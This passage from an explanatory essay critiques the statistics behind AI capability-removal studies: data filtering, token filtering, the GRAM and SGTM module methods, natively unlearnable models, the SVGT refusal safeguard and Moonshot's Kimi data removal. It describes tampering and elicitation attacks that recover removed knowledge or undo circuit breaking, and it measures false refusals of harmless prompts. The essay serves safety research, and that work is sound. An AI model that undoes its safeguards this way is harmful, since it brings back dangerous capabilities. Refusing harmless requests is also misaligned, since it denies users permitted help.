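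Shortcuts could have a large effect on the MMLU scores. One model showed no measurable knowledge when the answer options were hidden, yet it scored 40% on the full WMDP test. If shortcuts worked equally well on MMLU, the unfiltered model's 44.9% would be only about five points above what a model could score without the knowledge. MMLU may well have fewer shortcuts, but Deep Ignorance doesn't establish this. Scoring MMLU with hidden options, as Madaan and colleagues did, would have been an easy way to check.

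#### An unstable reading score

LAMBADA has no answer options, so it avoids these shortcuts, but its scores here are hard to trust because they seem to depend heavily on the style of text the model was last trained on. The unfiltered model scored 63.0% before annealing and 47.1% after it. Training on multiple-choice questions then raised its score by almost ten points, although those questions had little to do with completing passages from novels.

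Deep Ignorance reports two LAMBADA scores for the unfiltered model, 47.1% in the main results and 51.9% in the multiple-choice experiment before the extra training, and does not explain the difference. Using the higher score reduces the weak filter's apparent gain from 7.0 points to 2.2. On MMLU, the weak filter's loss is 0.1 points in the main results and 1.0 in the multiple-choice experiment.

LAMBADA accounts for 1.7 of the 1.8 points by which the weakly filtered model's headline average over the four benchmarks exceeds the unfiltered model's. Before annealing, however, the model with the blocklist filter scored 60.8% on LAMBADA, which is 2.2 points below the unfiltered model and more than item noise would easily explain. The released model's page compares every score, including this one, with the unfiltered model's score after annealing, so the loss appears there as a gain of 13.7 points.

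### One pretraining run per filter

O'Brien and colleagues repeated most of their attempts to recover the target knowledge, running each attack through the prompt or on the model's internal activations three times. They also tampered with the models by further training in four runs, two that changed all the weights and two that trained a small set of added ones. After 10,000 steps of training on biology papers, the filtered models still knew less of the target material than the unfiltered model. Further training quickly undid circuit breaking, even when it used only ordinary Wikipedia text.

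The error bars on these results show variation across attacks on fixed models, so they don't include variation from pretraining. For the tampering runs, they combine differences between two training methods with differences between seeds. The general benchmark scores have no error bars.

The study lists one released model for each combination of filters and mentions no second pretraining run with the same data. In the blog post, EleutherAI argues that it can make causal claims about filtering because all settings except the data were identical. Identical settings rule out other systematic causes, but differences between the models could still be due to chance.

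With one run on each side instead of three, the smallest drop in score that has an 80% chance of being detected rises from about 2.3σ to 4σ, where σ is the seed noise. Based on seed-noise estimates from other models of about this size, 4σ is 0.8 points on HellaSwag and 1.6 on PIQA and MMLU. There is no comparable estimate for LAMBADA.

HellaSwag scores appear to have been steady, judging by the released models. The five filtered models that the team annealed used different combinations of filters, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 points, close to the 0.21 that Madaan and colleagues found between seeds.

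MMLU scores look noisier. Before annealing, the unfiltered model scored 42.8%, the model with the blocklist filter 43.5% and a model with a milder filter 41.0%. The milder filter removes only part of what the blocklist removes, yet its model did 2.4 points worse. If missing text had caused the gap, the blocklist model would have scored lower, so the gap probably reflects differences between runs. If runs can differ by that much, the strong filter's loss of 1.7 points could also be due to chance.

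After annealing, all five filtered models scored below the unfiltered one on MMLU, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Their agreement is weak evidence of a loss because all five are compared with the same baseline. If filtering made no difference, the unfiltered model would have the highest score of the six about one time in six. The chance is probably nearer one in four, because the five filtered models seem to come from only three pretraining runs.

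#### What "no observed degradation" can mean

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) kept the phrase "no observed degradation" in the conference version of *Deep Ignorance*. The phrase is well supported for HellaSwag, where the score barely moved and a loss of one point would probably have shown. It is hard to defend for MMLU under the strong filter, because the team observed a lower score and can't tell whether filtering or chance caused it. It is not evidence that the models kept their ability in code, worked mathematics or knowledge of the pandemic, because the team didn't test these.

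The cost of pretraining helps justify training the unfiltered model only once. One full training run took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and the team did all its pretraining under a $476,000 contract. A second run of the unfiltered model would have meant giving up one of the filtered models. Testing more filters was a reasonable choice for a study mainly about whether filtering could withstand tampering.

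Repeating only part of the training would take less compute, however. Annealing uses one eleventh of the tokens, so repeating it with a new data order would take around 1,400 GPU-hours. This would not vary the first stage, but it would vary the stage that changed LAMBADA scores by 16 points. EleutherAI also released 101 checkpoints from the first stage of each model, and anyone can test the last twenty to get a rough estimate of the noise, as Heineman and colleagues propose. Circuit breaking takes far less training than either stage, and the study also mentions no repeats of it.

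Agreement between different kinds of benchmark is good evidence against broad damage, because a model that had become worse at language in general would probably not keep its score on both HellaSwag and PIQA. It is weaker evidence against small losses, because all four scores come from the same pair of models, and a lucky baseline or an unlucky filtered run could affect several at once. The benchmarks also agree less than the averages suggest, since two scores rose slightly and two fell under the strong filter.

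### Filtering individual tokens at many model sizes

Researchers can also check a result by training many smaller models instead of repeating a large run. Rathi and Radford (2026) did this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in target. They removed medicine from the training data and tried to keep biology, the near-domain control.

Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens as well as whole documents. Their document classifier marked 18% of the documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so discarding the documents also removes a lot of harmless text. A document filter also lets through many other documents that contain a few medical words. For token filtering, they trained a classifier to label each token and tried two ways of using the labels. In masking, the model still reads the medical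 tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In removal, a placeholder also replaces those tokens, so the model doesn't read them either.

They trained models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and measured the loss on medical, biological and other text. (The loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, so a higher loss means worse prediction.) For unfiltered models, loss L falls with training compute C roughly as

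L ∝ C^(−α),

which is a straight line when both are on logarithmic scales. Rathi and Radford used this line to find the compute C_b with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss as a filtered model trained with compute C_f. The slowdown is C_f/C_b. On medical text, it was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal at the largest size.

The 7,000 figure is less certain than the trend behind it. If training data grow in proportion to model size, the largest model uses about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown then corresponds to an unfiltered model smaller than any in the series, so the estimate extends the trend line beyond the data.

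#### A trend in place of repeated seeds

Each of the six model sizes gives a separate comparison between a filtered and an unfiltered model. If filtering had no effect and chance alone decided each comparison, all six gaps would have the same sign 3% of the time. If the effect is about the same at every size, averaging the six gaps gives a standard error of σ√(2/6), or 0.58σ, compared with 1.41σ for a single pair, where σ is the standard deviation of one model's score across seeds. The scatter of scores around a smooth line fitted across sizes gives an estimate of σ, which a single pair can't provide.

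Small models make this practical. If compute grows with the square of model size, the four smallest models in a series together use about a tenth as much compute as the largest.

The method depends on the trend being smooth. If damage appears only above a certain size, a line fitted to smaller models will not show it. If the effect changes with size, the average gap does not describe any particular model. The trend also cannot reveal an error that all the models share, such as a classifier that mislabels the same harmless subject every time.

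Rathi and Radford also varied how much they filtered, training 521-million-parameter models on data from which they had removed between 3% and 50% of the tokens. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology than document filtering did. Like Wang and colleagues' calibration, this comparison holds one side of the trade-off equal across methods. The curve was also consistent over many filter strengths, which is hard to attribute to one lucky run.

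The trend in retained ability is based only on loss, because models with fewer than a billion weights were too weak to give useful benchmark scores. Rathi and Radford ran multiple-choice tests only on their largest models, where token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on scores in other sciences or non-scientific subjects. They found a similar pattern when they scored the medical questions and the retained subjects with the answer options hidden.

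Rathi and Radford note that their scores for answers to general instructions, which dropped very slightly after filtering, come from a single seed. The benchmark results in *Deep Ignorance* have the same weakness. Rathi and Radford did use three seeds when they trained models to refuse medical questions.

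## GRAM, in which removable modules were judged on three seeds

Filtering the training data produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer who wants to offer virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory but withhold it from everyone else has to pretrain two models, and every further combination of subjects takes another run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get all the combinations from a single run. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), confines each sensitive subject to small parts of the model that a developer can switch off. The team, mostly from AE Studio, worked with Anthropic, whose *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that the removal "did not degrade general performance". The evidence for this is mainly three training runs per method, scored by prediction loss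 without any benchmarks.

### How the modules work

Besides its attention heads, each transformer layer has a block of neurons called an MLP. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds one much smaller MLP, a module, for each sensitive domain. If h is the input to the block, the output is

h_out = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N·E_N(h),

where E₁ is the core, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Every batch of training text carries a label, which determines what runs and what learns:

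- **General text.** The core runs and learns. With a set probability, one random module also runs and learns, so that the core works about equally well with a module on or off.
- **Text from a sensitive domain.** The core and that domain's module both run. The module always learns from the text, but the core and the other shared weights learn from it only with probability p.

The idea comes from *Gradient Routing* (2024), in which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues controlled which weights learn from which words. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, they directed learning from 20 virology-related words to a small group of neurons, then deleted those neurons. Loss rose by 1.94 on general web text and by only 1.69 on biology papers from the WMDP forget set, so the deletion at first harmed general performance more than performance on the targeted material. They then repaired the model with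 32 steps of training on general text and retrained it briefly on two of the biology papers. Afterward, loss was 0.03 above its original value on general text and 0.18 above it on the biology papers. With GRAM, the core does most of its training with the modules off, and the developer can delete a module without a repair step.

### The compute ratio

Loss is hard to interpret as a measure of retained ability, because a rise of 0.01 can be trivial early in training and expensive to undo late in training. Roland and colleagues convert it into training compute. Their baseline is an ordinary model of the same size, trained on all the data. For each kind of text, they proceed as follows:

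1. Measure the baseline's loss about 100 times during training.
2. Fit a curve to these measurements, L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. Measurements from all the baseline seeds go into one fit.
3. Invert the curve to find the number of steps at which the baseline reaches a given loss ℓ, which is s = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀.
4. Do this for the final loss of the model under test, and divide the result by the average for the finished baselines.

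A ratio of 1 means the model predicts the text as well as the finished baseline, and 0.5 means it predicts the text as well as the baseline did about halfway through training.

Step 4 also uses the fitted curve to convert the finished baseline's loss into a number of training steps, although the true number is known. If the curve fits badly near the end of training, the error affects both the numerator and the denominator and largely cancels.

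The ratio magnifies small differences in loss. If s₀ is negligible and α is 0.07, a hypothetical value, a loss 0.4% above the baseline's gives a ratio of 1.004^(−1/0.07), or 0.94, and a loss 1% above it gives 0.87. The ratio also magnifies seed noise by a factor of about 14, so if a method's loss varies by 0.1% between runs, its ratio varies by 1.4%.

### Scores for removal and retention

Roland and colleagues summarize each method with four averages. *Core* is the compute ratio on general text, *retain* is the ratio on sensitive domains left on, and *forget* is the ratio on domains switched off. *Elicited forget* is the forget ratio after an elicitation test, in which they briefly train the model on a small sample of the forgotten text. Higher scores are better for the first two averages and lower scores are better for the last two.

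They compared GRAM with three main alternatives:

- **Data filtering** trains a separate model for each of five profiles: general text alone, or general text with one sensitive domain.
- **LoRA adapters** are small sets of added weights. The researchers train a model on general text, freeze it, and then train one adapter for each domain.
- **MaxEnt** is an unlearning method for finished models. It trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token in forget text.

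The first experiment used a model with 26 million weights and two million generated children's stories, with four of the 48 story topics as the "sensitive" domains. The second used models with 800 million weights. Its data were 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, and about 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The exact scores for the larger models come from Roland and colleagues' project page.

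| Experiment | Score | GRAM | Filtering | LoRA adapters | MaxEnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, 26M | Core | 0.938 (0.029) | 0.961 (0.015) | 0.841 (0.023) | 0.961 (0.066) |
| Stories, 26M | Retain | 0.952 (0.030) | 0.962 (0.024) | 0.928 (0.033) | 0.934 (0.078) |
| Stories, 26M | Forget | 0.766 (0.017) | 0.780 (0.009) | 0.692 (0.021) | 0.840 (0.061) |
| Stories, 26M | Elicited forget | 0.855 (0.024) | 0.870 (0.012) | 0.774 (0.021) | 0.983 (0.051) |
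| Real text, 800M | Core | 0.959 (0.042) | 0.992 (0.047) | 0.947 (0.052) | 0.887 (0.168) |
| Real text, 800M | Retain | 0.965 (0.024) | 0.824 (0.085) | 0.979 (0.026) | 1.006 (0.063) |
| Real text, 800M | Forget | 0.543 (0.007) | 0.530 (0.009) | 0.514 (0.009) | 0.459 (0.145) |
| Real text, 800M | Elicited forget | 0.630 (0.021) | 0.578 (0.012) | 0.560 (0.009) | 0.906 (0.075) |

On real text, brief training raised MaxEnt's forget score from 0.459 to 0.906, but GRAM's only from 0.543 to 0.630. These scores are averages, and GRAM's results varied widely between domains. With only the virology module on, its ratio was 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity, so the model still predicted cybersecurity papers about as well as the baseline did three quarters of the way through training.

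GRAM's core score also depends on its settings. On the children's stories, raising p from 0 to 1 increased the core score from 0.90 to 0.97 and the forget score from 0.69 to 0.89. The increase in the core score is three times the gap between GRAM and filtering in the first experiment.

### Intervals from three runs

The numbers in brackets determine whether the core scores show a loss. Each method had three training runs with different seeds, and Roland and colleagues describe their error bars as 90% intervals for the mean.

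The mean of *n* runs has standard error s/√n, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs. The usual 95% multiplier of 1.96 is correct only when *s* is known exactly, and three runs give only a rough estimate of it. Three runs can have similar scores by chance, which makes *s* too small and the interval too narrow. Student's t-distribution corrects for this with a larger multiplier. With three runs, it is 2.92 for a 90% interval and 4.30 for a 95% interval.

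| Runs | Half-width, 90% | Half-width, 95% | Plausible true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5s | 9.0s | 0.4s to 32s |
| 3 | 1.7s | 2.5s | 0.5s to 6.3s |
| 5 | 1.0s | 1.2s | 0.6s to 2.9s |
| 10 | 0.6s | 0.7s | 0.7s to 1.8s |

Going from three runs to five halves the width of the 95% interval, a larger reduction than the square-root rule alone would give, because the estimate of *s* also improves. With three runs, an interval calculated using 1.96 contains the true mean only 81% of the time. Bars of one standard deviation contain it 77% of the time, and bars of one standard error only 58%. Readers therefore need to know which kind of bar a paper uses before comparing two methods.

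The last column shows why short error bars should not be read as a sign of a stable method. With three runs per method, one standard deviation has to be more than six times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. MaxEnt's interval for its core score on real text is four times as wide as GRAM's, so that difference could be due to chance. MaxEnt's interval runs from 0.72 to 1.06, which is consistent with either serious general damage or none.

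#### GRAM against filtering

On the children's stories, GRAM's core score was 0.938 (0.029) and filtering's was 0.961 (0.015). If the brackets are 90% half-widths, dividing them by 2.92 gives standard errors of 0.010 and 0.005. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.010² + 0.005²) ≈ 0.011.

The 95% multiplier is about 3.2 for two groups of three runs with unequal spread, so the difference is −0.023 ± 0.036, or anywhere from −0.059 to +0.013. These data are not enough to show either a loss or equality, although Roland and colleagues call the two scores comparable. GRAM would just pass with a non-inferiority margin of 0.06, which means accepting a loss worth 6% of the baseline's training compute, but it would fail with a margin of 0.05.

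If the spread stayed the same, five seeds per method would narrow the interval to about ±0.021, and about 16 seeds would narrow it to ±0.010. Filtering requires five models per seed, so 16 seeds would take 80 training runs.

Filtering's error bar is also shorter because it trains five models per seed. Roland and colleagues average over the five profiles within each seed before they calculate the interval. For filtering, this averages five separately trained models and cancels some of their noise, so its core score rests on 15 training runs. GRAM's core score rests on three runs, because its five profiles are the same model with different modules on, and almost no noise cancels when they are averaged. GRAM's half-width is about 0.03 both for single profiles and for their average. Filtering's half-widths range from 0.017 to 0.040 for single profiles, compared with 0.015 for the average.

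For the same reason, GRAM's lower core score in all five profiles is much weaker evidence than five independent comparisons would be.

#### Seven sizes as a better test

In the third experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with about 20 training tokens per weight. They tested only the profile that keeps virology.

| Weights | Runs per method | Core, filtering | Core, GRAM | Virology kept, filtering | Virology kept, GRAM |
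|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50M | 3 | 0.927 | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.939 |
| 100M | 3 | 0.917 | 0.897 | 0.915 | 0.953 |
| 200M | 3 | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.931 | 0.956 |
| 400M | 3 | 0.937 | 0.913 | 0.885 | 0.984 |
| 800M | 3 | 0.991 | 0.960 | 0.907 | 0.985 |
| 2B | 1 | 0.969 | 0.943 | 0.962 | 1.018 |
| 5B | 1 | 0.977 | 0.957 | 1.006 | 1.506 |

GRAM's core score is below filtering's at all seven sizes, and chance alone would give all seven gaps the same sign only 1.6% of the time. The average gap is 0.020, with a 95% interval from 0.012 to 0.028 if the gaps are treated as independent. GRAM probably leaves the model with slightly less general ability than filtering does, although the results at any single size could not have shown this.

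The gap is small, equivalent to about 2% of training compute, and may come from the settings more than the method. In these runs, GRAM trained on the sensitive text three or four times as often as its share of the data implied, and on less general text to keep total compute constant. That would replace about 2% of the general text, enough to account for the whole gap.

### What the error bars leave out

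All the ratios for one kind of text have the same denominator, an average over three baseline runs, and the error bars do not include the noise in that average. This hardly matters for comparing GRAM with filtering, because if the denominator were 1% too high, both ratios would be 1% too low and the difference between them would barely change.

Leaving out the baseline's noise matters more for the claim that a method stays near the baseline. If baseline runs vary as much as GRAM runs do, including the baseline's noise makes the standard error of GRAM's distance from the baseline 1.4 times as large. The factor is about 2.2 for filtering on the children's stories, because filtering's own standard error is smaller there.

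Anthropic's statement about general performance could mean that a GRAM model is as good as an ordinary model trained on everything, or that deleting a module does a GRAM model no further harm. On the first reading, the 90% interval for GRAM's core score at 800 million weights runs from 0.917 to 1.001, even before counting noise in the baseline. That is consistent with either no loss or a loss equivalent to 8% of training compute. GRAM also scored below 1 at all seven model sizes. The evidence for the second reading is better. When Roland and colleagues gradually turned single modules from fully off to fully on, the core score stayed flat.

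Switching on several modules together seems to lower the core score. It was 0.960 (0.042) with only virology on and 0.902 (0.030) with all four modules on, a combination not used in training. Treating these scores as independent gives a 95% interval for the drop of about 0.01 to 0.11. The true interval is probably narrower, since both scores come from the same three models. Roland and colleagues state that enabling multiple modules "does not degrade performance", which fits the virology score much better than the core score. With adapters, the core score fell further, from 0.948 to 0.761, when all four were active.

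### The unexpected score at 5 billion weights

GRAM's retain score on virology rose slowly from 0.94 to 1.02 over the first six model sizes, then jumped to 1.51 at the seventh, 5B parameters. Taken literally, that score means the 5B model predicted virology papers as well as the baseline would have after about 50% more training. At the same size, filtering scored 1.006 and adapters scored 1.048.

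Only one 5B model was trained with each method, so the variation between seeds at that size is unknown. The three GRAM runs at 800 million weights had a standard deviation of about 0.016 on the same score. If the noise at 5B were similar, the jump would be around 30 standard deviations, and a lucky seed would be an unlikely explanation.

Roland and colleagues traced it to gradient accumulation. When a batch is too large for the computer's memory, the training program splits it into smaller pieces, adds up the weight changes computed from each piece, and updates the model once. The older version of their program drew all the pieces in one update from the same kind of text, whereas the newer version mixes general and sensitive text in each update. The older version lowered GRAM's retain scores, so the team compensated by training the model on more of the sensitive text. At 5B they switched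 to the newer version but kept the extra text.

To check this explanation, they trained 200-million-weight models both ways, with one seed each and no extra sensitive text. All the ratios use a baseline trained the newer way.

| Model | Accumulation | Core | Retain | Forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | Older | 0.95 | 0.76 | – |
| Ordinary model | Newer | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| GRAM | Older | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
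| GRAM | Newer | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.69 |
| LoRA adapters | Older | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| LoRA adapters | Newer | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

The newer version raised GRAM's retain score by 0.36, a large enough gain to make the explanation convincing even with single runs. It is less clear why it helps GRAM so much more than adapters. Roland and colleagues suspect that general text had been diluting what the modules learned, but they have not confirmed this.

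More seeds at 5B would not have revealed the cause. Three runs with the same program and settings would probably all have scored about 1.5, and the short error bar would have made the result look reliable. Repeating a run with different seeds measures the variation within one procedure, but an error in the procedure shifts every run in the same direction. The trend across sizes showed that something was wrong, and an experiment that changed only the accumulation identified the cause.

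The difference in training program versions, shown in the first row of the table, also affects results for the smaller models. An ordinary model with nothing removed scored only 0.95 on core and 0.76 on retain when the team trained it with the older version. Below 5B, the baselines in the scaling experiment used the newer version and every other method used the older one. The older version therefore probably caused part of the shortfall from 1.0 at those sizes, for both filtering and GRAM. Comparisons between filtering and GRAM are safer because both used the same version at each size, though GRAM's extra sensitive text may still explain why it retained more virology than filtering.

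The team ran each method with three seeds on models of up to 800 million weights, but only once at 2 billion and 5 billion, so the results for the models closest to practical size have no error bars. A run at 5 billion weights takes about 39 times as much compute as one at 800 million. Cloud and colleagues used a 28-million-weight model in their main language experiment, which was small enough to run each method at least five times.

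### Loss as a stand-in for benchmarks

Roland and colleagues list the reliance on loss as a limitation. Like other continuous scores, loss is usually less noisy than accuracy, and researchers have found that it predicts benchmark scores well in ordinary models. That relation might not hold after an intervention. A model with a module removed could have the same average loss as an ordinary model but do better on some tasks and worse on others.

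Like a macro-average, the core score can also hide selective losses. General training text was 83% web pages, 15% code and 1% scientific papers. If the test text has the same mix, a loss only on scientific papers would hardly affect the score. A separate ratio for code would have been especially useful, because one of the removed domains was a programming language and the core includes all the other languages. The study also has no near-domain control for virology, such as harmless biology, although its general text must include some.

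Benchmarks were a realistic option for at least the larger models, since a 5B model trained on 99 billion tokens should score well above chance on tests such as HellaSwag and PIQA.

### Natively unlearnable models and four benchmarks

A related method does have benchmark scores. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a one-billion-weight model on Wikipedia so that a developer could remove any one of about six million articles. The model cannot have a separate module for each article, so the articles share a pool of neurons. In each layer, 500 neurons are active for all text and another 8,000 form the pool. Each article activates a random set of 100 neurons from the pool, determined by its title. Details found in only one article tend to collect in that article's set, while facts that many articles repeat collect in the 500 neurons that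 are always active. To unlearn an article, the developer turns off that article's set.

Ghosal and colleagues compared this design with a standard transformer of equal size. The table gives accuracy with what they label standard deviations, and adds the item standard error expected from the number of questions.

| Benchmark | Natively unlearnable | Standard | Item standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
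| ARC-Easy | 0.428 ± 0.009 | 0.434 ± 0.010 | 0.010 |
| WinoGrande | 0.530 ± 0.014 | 0.510 ± 0.015 | 0.014 |
| PIQA | 0.643 ± 0.011 | 0.645 ± 0.010 | 0.011 |
| SciQ | 0.639 ± 0.016 | 0.631 ± 0.015 | 0.015 |

The GRAM paper concludes that the two models match "within one standard deviation". On WinoGrande, the new design scored 0.020 higher than the standard model, a gap larger than either model's standard deviation (0.014 and 0.015). The claim holds only if it refers to the standard deviation of the difference, √(0.014² + 0.015²) = 0.0205. The higher score is no sign of damage, but the result is weak evidence about retention either way, because the standard model scored only one point above chance.

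The last column suggests that the ± values describe item noise, since they are almost exactly what the choice of questions would produce for a single model. Ghosal and colleagues also don't say how many training runs they used. If the values do describe item noise, they don't measure how much the scores would change with another seed.

The stated error on the average is also wrong, because it is too large. The two models averaged 0.560 and 0.555, each with a stated error of 0.013, which is about the mean of the four separate errors. For four independent benchmarks, the correct figure is about 0.006, which gives the difference between the averages a 95% interval from −0.013 to +0.023. With a two-point margin, the design would pass on the average score if only item noise is considered.

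These benchmarks compare two ways of building a model, not the same model before and after a removal. Ghosal and colleagues have a better control for removal. They tested 200 facts that appear in several articles and 200 that appear in only one. When they switched off an article's neurons, the model mostly lost the facts found only there and kept the shared ones, as a model retrained without the article did. NPO and gradient ascent damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates. None of the four benchmarks could provide a near-domain control as close to the removed material as these shared facts.

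### Trade-off curves over a whole training run

GRAM's final scores don't provide a way to compare a method that removes more with one that keeps more. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) address this by plotting each method's progress through training. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), reserves a few attention heads and neurons for the target subject and stops labeled target text from changing any other weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

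The GRAM researchers trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, with biology as the target for removal. At regular checkpoints they measured the loss on biology and on general subjects such as culture and history, then plotted the two losses as a curve. At any given general loss, the better method is the one with the higher biology loss. Wang and colleagues' calibration also compares methods at equal retention, but it uses mixing weights instead of checkpoints.

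SGTM's curve lay above those of two filters. The weak filter discarded articles classified as biology, and the strict one also discarded those classified as medicine, chemistry or environmental science. SGTM's stronger removal was therefore not just a result of the model being worse at everything.

A curve can still favor a method that no developer would choose, because comparing models at equal general loss matches the finished SGTM model with a filtered model from partway through training. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a bilingual model and left 1% of the Spanish text unlabeled. The finished SGTM model was about as good at English as the filtered model was after 80% of training. A developer with a fixed budget would be choosing between the finished filtered model, which is better at English, and the finished SGTM model, which retains less Spanish.

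Shilov and colleagues converted the loss of the finished Wikipedia models into a compute penalty. The penalty resembles one minus the compute ratio, except that it uses a curve through finished models of four sizes instead of the checkpoints of one baseline.

| Test text | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| General subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
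| Biology (target) | 95% | 96% | 99% |

The filters have negative penalties on general subjects because they replaced the discarded articles with more general text. SGTM's 5% appears as 6% elsewhere in the paper, which gives no interval for it even though the underlying losses are averages of three runs. GRAM's core scores vary by one or two percentage points between seeds, so a difference of that size should be reported with an error bar.

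The middle row has less need of one because its differences are so large. SGTM lost the equivalent of 38% of training compute on subjects close to biology, more than seven times its loss on general ones. GRAM's evaluation has no such row, so GRAM could have a similar loss in harmless biology despite its core score of 0.96.

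## Safeguards on chat models, where test questions rarely trigger the safeguard

Unlearning, filtering and removable modules take knowledge out of a model. Developers can also leave the knowledge in place and add a safeguard that acts only when a request looks risky, usually by making the model refuse. General benchmarks are a poor measure of how much such a safeguard reduces a model's usefulness, because few of their questions look risky. If a share *q* of a benchmark's questions trigger the safeguard, and the model used to answer a share *p* of those correctly, refusing all of them lowers the score by *q* × *p*. If one question in 500 triggers it and the model used to answer 55% of those correctly, the score falls by about 0.1 points. But a pharmacist or a security engineer might trigger the same safeguard with one harmless question in ten.

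Scoring by answer letter hides refusals, as it did with rejection-based unlearning. Developers therefore also need to count false refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Like a near-domain control for unlearning, this test checks whether the safeguard also affects harmless material close to its target.

### A guidance module on Llama-3.2-3B

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, add a safety module called SVGT to a finished model without changing the model's own weights. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 28 layers, it works as follows:

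1. The module reads the activations at layer 20 and condenses them into a vector **z** of 256 numbers.
2. A small classifier D gives **z** a risk score, s = max(0, D(**z**)).
3. The module computes the change to **z** that would lower the risk fastest, Δ**z** = −η · s · ∇s/‖∇s‖², where η sets the step size.
4. It converts this correction into five to ten extra vectors, called bridge tokens, and places them after the user's request, where the later layers take them into account. It updates them every five tokens as the answer grows.

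For a harmless request, D(**z**) should be below zero, which makes s and the correction zero. Chen and colleagues expect the bridge tokens to be nearly neutral in that case. But the module still inserts them, so the model doesn't process a harmless question exactly as it did before.

The safeguard reduced the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 67.0% to 18.5%. The table shows Chen and colleagues' results on harmless material, with unpaired 95% intervals calculated from the number of questions.

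| Test | Questions | Without SVGT | With SVGT | Change, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1,000 | 55% | 53% | −2 | −6.4 to +2.4 |
| GSM8K | 500 | 64% | 61% | −3 | −9.0 to +3.0 |
| False refusals | 250 | 14.8% | 16.4% | +1.6 | −4.8 to +8.0 |

Chen and colleagues call the two accuracy drops modest. The intervals are about ±4 points for MMLU and ±6 points for GSM8K, so the results are compatible with no loss or with the model failing one in seven of the mathematics problems it could previously solve. Neither result would pass a non-inferiority test with a two-point margin.

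A paired comparison might have settled the question. If 5% of the MMLU answers flipped between right and wrong, the interval would shrink to ±1.4 points and the loss would be significant. If 10% flipped, the interval would be ±2.0 points and the loss would be borderline. On GSM8K, a three-point loss would be significant with 10% of answers flipped but not with 20%. The paper gives only rounded totals, without flip counts or error bars. Using every question in both benchmarks would also have helped, without further training, by narrowing even the unpaired intervals to ±1.2 points on MMLU and ±3.7 on GSM8K.

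Perplexity gives another reason to doubt that the module is neutral on harmless text. It is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better. Chen and colleagues averaged it over Wikipedia passages and safe chat answers. SVGT raised it from 6.71 to 7.34 (9%) on Llama-3.2-3B. A system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that told the model to refuse harmful requests raised it to only 6.92. On the three other models, SVGT changed perplexity by less than 3% in either direction. They ran MMLU and GSM8K only on Llama, so the drops in benchmark scores may be smaller on the other models.

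SVGT also increases response time by 52 to 65%. This delay affects every request, but accuracy scores don't measure it.

### Counting false refusals

The 250 harmless prompts in the last row of the table come from the XSTest benchmark. They share words with harmful requests, as in a question about how to kill a Python process. The original model refused 37 of them and the model with SVGT refused 41. This difference is not statistically significant, whichever prompts each model refused. Even if SVGT caused four new refusals and reversed none, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.125.

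The net change of four probably combines changes in both directions. Chen and colleagues give four examples of sensitive but answerable questions, and the original model refuses two that the model with SVGT answers. Because they chose these examples, we can't tell from them how often this happens.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the module reacts more to real harm than to alarming words. Their results on 100 other XSTest prompts support this better than the false-refusal count does. These prompts were probably harmful, since the team also counted harmful answers to them, and refusals rose from 35% to 61%. The 95% interval for that increase is 13 to 39 points, while the interval for harmless prompts has an upper limit of 8 points. The safeguard is clearly selective, though how much it hinders users with sensitive questions remains uncertain.

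The extra refusals matter more to users who often ask questions like those in XSTest. If the measured increase of 1.6 percentage points is correct, a user who asks only such questions receives one extra refusal in about 60 requests. If these questions make up 1% of all harmless traffic, the average user receives one extra refusal in about 6,000 requests.

A developer would need about 1,700 prompts to have a 50% chance of showing that false refusals rose by less than two percentage points, using the unpaired 90% interval and a starting rate of 15%. Pairing would cut this to about 340 prompts if 5% of the outcomes flipped.

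Refusals are also hard to count. On HarmBench, Chen and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". They label one printed answer from the older model GPT-2 a refusal, although it begins "I cannot recommend it enough" and goes on to praise resources for preserving artifacts. The method can also make the opposite error, counting an evasive answer as help because it contains none of the listed phrases.

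### Training data removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, faced a similar measurement problem in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that it made by training its earlier Kimi K3 further. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company saw the model's ability to exploit software flaws rise during this training, traced the rise to security material in two training stages, and removed that material while keeping the general coding tasks. Moonshot filtered the training data rather than adding a safeguard that watches for risky requests, but ordinary coding tests are just as unlikely to cover what the filtering removed.

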